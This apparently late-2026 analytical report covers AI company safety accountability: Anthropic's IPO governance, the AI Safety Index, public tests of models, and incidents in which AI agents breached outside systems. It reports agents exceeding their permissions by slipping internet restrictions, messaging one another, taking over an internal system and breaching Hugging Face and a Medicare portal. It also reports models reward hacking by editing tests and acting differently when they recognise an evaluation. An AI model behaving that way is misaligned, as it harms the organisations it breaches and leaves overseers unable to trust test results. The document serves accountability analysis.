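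Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold the shares. It could therefore pause for a few months and still meet a year of those commitments, even if many customers left. A pause of several years would be far harder, because it would owe money for chips while the models that bring in its revenue became outdated. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances to support a pause, but it dropped that promise the following year.

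### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's governance is unusual, and anyone who wants to know whether safety will prevail over profit has to work through it. The main powers, as the Tech Portal and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describe them, are these:

| Holder | Power | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders | Nobody on those votes, while at least three founders remain |
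| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Founders and employees acting together |
| Non-founder employees | Votes on a narrow set of issues | The founders, on most other matters |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share | The founders |
| Strategic partners holding a separate class of share | No vote, except where the law requires one | Not applicable |

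If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares lapse. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He describes the trust as a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

This differs from the impression that Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* gave in 2023, when it reported that the founders were ceding control of the board to experts with a limited financial interest in the company. The trust does now choose a majority of directors, as promised, but the founders and employees, who can overrule it, have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares. Anthropic did disclose in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

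The arrangement could protect safety or weaken it, because outside shareholders could not force the founders to speed up releases or overrule them if they became careless. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors they might find it difficult to replace its directors and managers.

Investors have one other legal route. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic was incorporated, a holder of about $2 million of shares in such a listed company can sue over that balance. That is roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price, which a pension fund could easily buy. The suit would be difficult to win because the law gives directors wide discretion over the balance.

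### Whether the warnings bind anyone

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards AI that acts more independently, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. He called this a governance issue, not an ordinary technology risk. Such critics are right that a warning doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. If the company lost control of a model next year, it could point out that it had warned investors.

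The usual defence is that a risk section is meant to list dangers, and that companies describe their plans for addressing them elsewhere in the prospectus. A specific warning also has legal value, mainly to the company, because it makes it harder for investors to claim they didn't know about the risk.

That protection could help safety by giving Anthropic more freedom to stop work on a dangerous model, though it still has no duty to do so. If it stopped and its shares fell, investors might complain that nobody had told them safety could cost them money, but Anthropic has already told them.

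Warnings that protect Anthropic against claims by its investors could also give other plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups argue that the companies knowingly built systems they couldn't control, and cite executives' past remarks about catastrophe as support, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

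The warnings are fairly weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers would give founders similar advice to disclose the risk of extinction whether or not the founders feared it. The warnings also don't refute David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering, because the law punishes companies far more readily for understating their risks than for exaggerating them.

Statements of fact and promises are more informative, since Anthropic would be liable if it got them wrong. Its refusal to promise that it will slow down unilaterally is therefore useful evidence of which public statements it was willing to stand behind when being wrong could cost it billions. But the missing promise doesn't prove that the founders never meant to slow down. They may intend to pause if they must and still have accepted their lawyers' advice not to say so.

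### The listing and what followed

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic in mid-October to delay the sale until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* quotes his office as saying they would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the share indices they track. This limits what disclosure can do, because a fund that must buy every company in an index can't avoid the shares, even if its managers find the prospectus alarming.

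Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened talks with Levine, but the company did not delay. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signatories, who include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while retreating from its commitments, and cite its abandoned promise to pause. An investor would struggle to base a lawsuit on that example, since Anthropic keeps both the old and new policies on its website.

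The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. The 93 pages of risks evidently didn't put buyers off, though the price doesn't show whether they disbelieved the warnings or thought the likely profits worth the danger.

No shareholder appears to have sued over the safety statements so far. A suit under the 1933 Act would make little sense while the shares trade above the $83 offer price, because the law measures losses from that price, even for someone who paid $111.50. Buyers would also have to show that their shares came from the registered sale, which may be hard for people who bought on the market, because employees could sell some of their existing shares there from the first day.

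The SEC's view of the safety passages is not yet known. Its staff normally publish their comments on a filing, with the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters could show whether the SEC asked Anthropic to support or remove any of its safety claims.

OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft of its prospectus and expects to list in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet compare the equivalent passages with Anthropic's. OpenAI's four-year computing pledge ends in July 2027. Investors will be able to sue if OpenAI claims in a prospectus that it kept the pledge and that claim is materially false.

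## The AI Safety Index and public safety tests

Grades from outsiders should be more independent than Anthropic's prospectus, which it wrote itself, or its certificates, which it paid for. The best known are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, especially from AI. This edition, the index's fourth, came out in July and ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+.

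### How the institute made the index

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, press reports and test results. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that five of eight companies answered the previous survey.

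The staff then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety tests, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies and treats risks, and who decides |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
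| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, lobbying |

Seven unpaid reviewers, mostly academics, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. Information sharing therefore makes up only a sixth of the final score, though it has more than a quarter of the indicators.

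### The scores

| Company | Grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

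On the institute's scale, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C was less significant than it sounded.

The larger changes were lower in the ranking. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment and cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children. xAI had also stopped answering the survey. The comparison covers a fairly short period, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered evidence up to 8 November 2025.

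Existential safety was the weakest domain. Reviewers wrote that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI more capable than people. They graded these companies above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised companies for relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Nobody has shown what an adequate plan would look like, so a D+ may partly reflect the state of the science, although an F for having no plan is still a criticism of the company.

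The institute had not published a Winter 2026 edition by early December, so its latest grades predate the Hugging Face attack, the pauses that followed, and Anthropic's prospectus.

### Weaker pledges and reassuring words

The index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

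The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. The two versions of Anthropic's policy clearly show the change. The panel's complaint about OpenAI concerns a clause on competitors in its framework that dates from April 2025, so this was not a new retreat. The report gives much less detail on the other two companies, saying that Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has also backslid.

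Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also said he would support a pause. The institute objects that neither his proposal nor the conditional offers from Anthropic and OpenAI define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

The index also found that conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of their leaders' reassuring words. Reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public concern about AI with Google's political record, which they found "largely uncooperative on policy". They noted that OpenAI opposed SB 53, reversed its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and was connected to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI regulation. Elon Musk personally supported the stronger California bill that Newsom vetoed, but xAI was silent on most policy questions.

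Nearly all of this concerns lobbying. It is good evidence that a chief executive's speeches are a poor guide to what the company will ask legislators for, but weaker evidence of how carefully its engineers test a model. Hassabis also doesn't run Google's lobbying. In August, after the panel had finished, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### Objections to the index

The institute takes sides on AI policy. It organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Some of the index's reviewers also have strong views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls companies'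 lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

The institute answers that it leaves the grading to independent experts without conflicts of interest. That helps, though the institute still chose the experts, the indicators and the evidence. A harsh panel would lower every company's grade without changing their order, so the ranking is more robust than the grades. But the choice of indicators can still affect the ranking. Another indicator gives credit to companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Anthropic does this often, while Mistral plays down such risks. David Sacks would say the institute is rewarding fear-mongering.

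The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether seven people agreed on a C or some gave a B and others a D. Not every reviewer graded every domain. Confidentiality presumably lets academics be frank about companies that fund research and hire their students, but the institute could protect them and still publish the range of grades in each domain. Without that range, readers have no basis for treating the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as meaningful. They can at least check the evidence, because the report prints the companies' survey answers and the full sheets that the reviewers saw.

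A company can also raise its grade by publishing more, as it could in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. In December, the institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

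If the information-sharing domain is removed, the top four companies all score lower but stay in the same order. This is only a partial test of how much disclosure affects the ranking, because the other domains also depend on it. The institute can fairly argue that hidden safeguards give outsiders no reason for confidence.

Mistral, which publishes open models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't fit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators do count against open models. One measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and this is very hard to prevent once people have the weights. But that reflects a real difference in risk, because a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

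Openness also can't explain most of Mistral's score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud publish open models too, and both ranked above xAI, whose main models are closed. Mistral could have published a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul, or a whistleblowing policy while keeping its models open. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

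### First place with a C+

The panel grades each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals, so the company that ranks first can still get a C+. In principle, all nine companies could have earned an A.

The panel gave several reasons why the leaders did not get better grades. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost no company had let an independent party review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The existential safety domain accounts for much of the remaining shortfall in their grades. Without it, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9, a B-.

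The index supports calling Anthropic the safety leader only in the sense that seven reviewers judged its documented practices in June 2026 to be better than those of eight named competitors. That is much more useful to a business choosing between those nine companies than to a legislator deciding whether any of them should be releasing such models at all. The Center for AI Safety's statement in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI company didn't contradict the ranking, because a company can be safer than its competitors without being safe. One of the index's reviewers worried about people confusing the two, and warned of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

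*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) overstates the rank by opening with the claim that independent experts call Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, which the panel never said. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how Claude had been used, and that such a use wouldn't break the company's rules because a human made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

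Anthropic still received the best grade for current harms, a B-. Military use was one of nine indicators, and reviewers also gave the company credit for good test results and for its limits on domestic surveillance. Someone who cares mainly about military use will learn little from the overall rank.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the grades are not a certification, an audit or a ranking of products. A company that advertised its first place in the index would be stating a fact. If it called itself "the safest AI company", it would be claiming more than the grades show, as a vendor does when it presents a management certificate as proof that its model is safe.

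### Testing the models themselves

Two projects launched in December 2026 leave companies' policies aside and measure how their models behave.

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests its program is supposed to pass. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Others measure manipulative design, ideological bias and needlessly long output.

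| Test | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% | xAI's Grok 4.7, 50.9%; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7%; Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models were close behind Google's on prompt injection. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the source of the Kimi figure, concludes that a model's performance varies greatly with the type of test. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained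 pressure, which a single-question test would miss.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, but it doesn't seem to have favoured Nvidia on prompt injection, where an Nvidia model came last. Its connection to OpenAI is more awkward, because Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but OpenAI's first place for reward hacking would be more credible if a group without such ties reproduced it.

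The other project is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, from a company that compares AI models for buyers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects. It combines four public sets of test questions with one the company wrote, which checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

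The score gives refusals more weight than helpfulness. If refusals counted double in the average, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 40% of harmless ones would score about 79. One that refused 90% and answered 95% would score about 92. A model that refused everything would score about 67, so a developer couldn't get the top score that way.

Nvidia, Microsoft and 24 other named organisations, including Gray Swan, supported the launch or the list of risks published with it. Partners helped identify which harms mattered most, and several of them develop models themselves. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, because the right answer there depends on judgement or context. This makes the results harder to dispute, but a good score doesn't show how a model handles those subjects. Refusing bad requests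 is also different from behaving well on a long, legitimate task.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters the developers have added. It runs open models on its own machines without such filters. Testing without filters reflects how an attacker would use an open model, but it is less fair to a business that runs one behind good filters. Kolter argues that such a business should still want to know how the model behaves without them.

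### Why the rankings differ

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published another ranking in July, based on how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt to break them, and that FAR.AI found no universal method of doing so for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

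| Company | AI Safety Index | Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | Cost of breaking safeguards (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, C+ | 4.1% | No general method found below $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2nd, C | 0.8% | No general method found below $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, C | 62.8% | Much lower |
| xAI | 7th, F | 50.9% | Much lower |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above the other two companies in all three columns, although their order varies. This modestly supports the idea that companies with better documented safety work also make better behaved models. With only four companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, or it could arise because Anthropic and OpenAI have more money and staff for safety than most.

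Google is the hardest company to rank. It is third in the index, but in the tracker it is worst for reward hacking and best at resisting prompt injection. This is partly because the results come from different products. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper, faster line, while Gemini 4 Argon is its most advanced model, and a company may put more work into one than the other. The tests also measure different failures, so a model can be very good at ignoring a stranger's hidden instructions and still cheat on the task it was given. The index grades the company as a whole, and a third of the index's domains cover governance and disclosure.

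The same split appears within the index, which uses some tests of models as evidence, including Stanford University's AIR benchmark, based on the risks that governments and companies name in their policies. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded AIR scores of 0.93 out of 1 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.90 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet Anthropic ranked first in the index. Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, but its model scored 0.79, higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74. On another Stanford test, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude 0.97 and even Grok 4 0.84 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These scores do little to distinguish the companies because they are all high and close together.

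A buyer who wants an agent to read incoming email should therefore look first at prompt injection results. Someone deciding whether to believe a developer's promises about its next model will learn more from the index than from safety tests, which can only measure models that already exist.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use, which is becoming less safe to assume. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that models can alter their behaviour to suit the context, which complicates safety testing. In December, OpenAI said its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest.

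This can happen without the model plotting anything. Test questions often look artificial, with invented companies, tidy files and an unusually easy chance to misbehave. A model may have learned in training that good behaviour is rewarded in situations like these, without learning the same about ordinary work.

This could change a ranking as well as the scores. Suppose one model cheats on 20% of real tasks but never cheats when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured rate will be 2%. A second model cheats on 5% of tasks and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 5%. The tracker would rank the first model higher, although it cheats four times as often in practice. A test can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model mistakes it for a harmless game and does things it would not do for a real customer.

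Nobody has shown that models' ability to recognise tests explains any company's place in the December results. A model that scored 62.8% for reward hacking has a problem whether or not it recognised the test. The low scores are in doubt, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get the same score as one that always behaves well. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Developers can also compare test results with records of what their models did in real use, which are held inside the companies.

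## What companies disclosed after their AI agents entered outside systems in 2026

Some of those internal records became public in 2026, after AI agents in tests or training at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems that belonged to other organisations. Meta also reported an incident. The company running an agent holds the logs, so outsiders often learn of an incident only if the company tells them. The incidents are therefore a good test of the companies' claim to be accountable. Readers can judge much of that claim by when the company knew, when it told the organisation affected, and when the public found out.

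### Seven cases

| Case | Event | Company knew | Company told the affected party | Public learned | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier alerts | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
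| OpenAI: German wiki | Unknown | Weeks before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Meta |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | A press report |

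Anthropic disclosed its first three breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. Google confirmed its case only after a press report. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (in Ukrainian). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened.

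Too many dates are unknown to rank the companies fairly. OpenAI's delays look worst partly because Hugging Face and the Australian government published their own accounts, while most of what is known about the other companies' cases comes from what those companies chose to disclose.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly after connecting its agents to the attack on 20 July, telling Hugging Face that day and the public the next. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Some OpenAI staff had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks.

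These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking skill, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system and shut it down. But those leading incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack began four days later.

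On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI mostly concedes this, writing that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders who measure a company's delay only from the day it "knew" will judge it too leniently if it was slow to understand its own alerts.

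Hugging Face had published its own technical account by 29 July, Fortune (2026) reports, four weeks before OpenAI's. OpenAI also revised what it had said, adding, for example, that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its forthcoming Astra model was not involved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that reporting fails when claims are changed silently, not when dated corrections like these are published. That seems right, since a company that must get everything right the first time will say nothing for months.

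### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case is in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them.

OpenAI gave an experimental, internal-only model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Early on 19 June, local time, the model gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed at the time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model read any patient's records.

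OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, and OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a spokesperson attributing the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Sam Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the notice arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

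OpenAI emailed the notice at 2.42 am to a public address for reporting security flaws. It called the matter a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but most of the nine-day delay came from the agency's own checks and from passing the news up to ministers.

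The email was also wrong about credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in a public statement that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). An agency needs to know at once if its credentials have been taken, because it may have to replace them. The correction also weakens OpenAI's excuse for the delay, since the notice was still inaccurate after four weeks of validating the facts.

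On 16 September, when the agency already had the email, OpenAI published reports on six other cases of unexpected behaviour by its models but left out the Medicare breach. An aide to the responsible minister read about the six cases and asked whether OpenAI would publish this one too. The agency's security chief replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. It is not clear whether OpenAI agreed, but the government was in no hurry for the news to come out either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. The announcement came 96 days after the breach.

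Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon opened with an apology. He said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited in order to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it is better to give partial information early. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

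The government finished a rapid review of the case in November and accepted all 18 recommendations. HeadTopics reported that the breach broke no current law. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the breach minor, and OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences.

### What the companies had promised

Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers and published their findings on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI said that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, or unintended behaviour by models. It distinguished the case from the one at Hugging Face, where it had followed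 the usual procedure for a security incident. This distinction has some merit, because the Hugging Face case involved another company's security, while the wiki posts looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

But OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice in full. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. It is arguable whether the code covers the Medicare case, because the model was unreleased and the portal it breached was outside Europe. If the code does apply, OpenAI's report was due by 17 August. Reports under the code go to the EU's AI Office, not to the victim or the public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki incident, but would not tell Fortune when it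 arrived.

Anthropic and Google signed the same code, but outsiders can't tell whether they met its deadlines without knowing when the companies learned of their breaches. Meta did not sign the code. Like the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach probably fell outside California's reporting duty.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) governs how the company tells software makers about flaws it finds in their products. OpenAI followed this practice with JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw on 6 July, the day after responders took the compromised system offline. The Medicare email to Services Australia reads like the same kind of notice. Such a notice doesn't suit a company whose agent has already used the flaw to take files, though it is a sensible way to report a bug. The agency whose files OpenAI's agent had taken waited at least 29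 days to be told, compared with about a day for JFrog.

On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate and publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets:

| Kind of incident | Target for telling the public |
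|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, as when outsiders may need notice | None |

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the slowest track of its new framework, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That track has no deadline, though it covers the incidents that matter most to outsiders. The Medicare breach presumably would have gone into it too, so OpenAI could have taken just as long to publish that breach without missing a target.

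The framework improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", often because it waited to collect several cases in one report. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered at least two of the six cases on 25 May. It published them 114 days later. OpenAI now says it will publish a case even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. Kwon went further in Sydney, saying the company would notify affected organisations immediately. If OpenAI does so, the framework's lack of a deadline will matter less for victims, though it will still matter for the public.

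### Pauses and a shelved release

In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps that required time and probably money. This makes those steps stronger evidence of commitment to safety than apologies or most frameworks, which take little effort to issue.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, and paused Astra work that lacked stronger controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026).

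Another agent got past its internet restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

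Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Action | Promised beforehand? | What prompted it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work | Largely | Its own assessment of the model | Little |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | No | The Hugging Face attack, among other reasons | Little |
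| OpenAI pauses work with tools in September | Only the stop to the affected run | New incidents | Little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | In part | Failed internal tests | That the model did not come out in October |
| Anthropic halts evaluations and pauses training environments | No | Breaches during its own tests | Whether partners' evaluations stopped |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate | No | The Hugging Face attack | The published findings |

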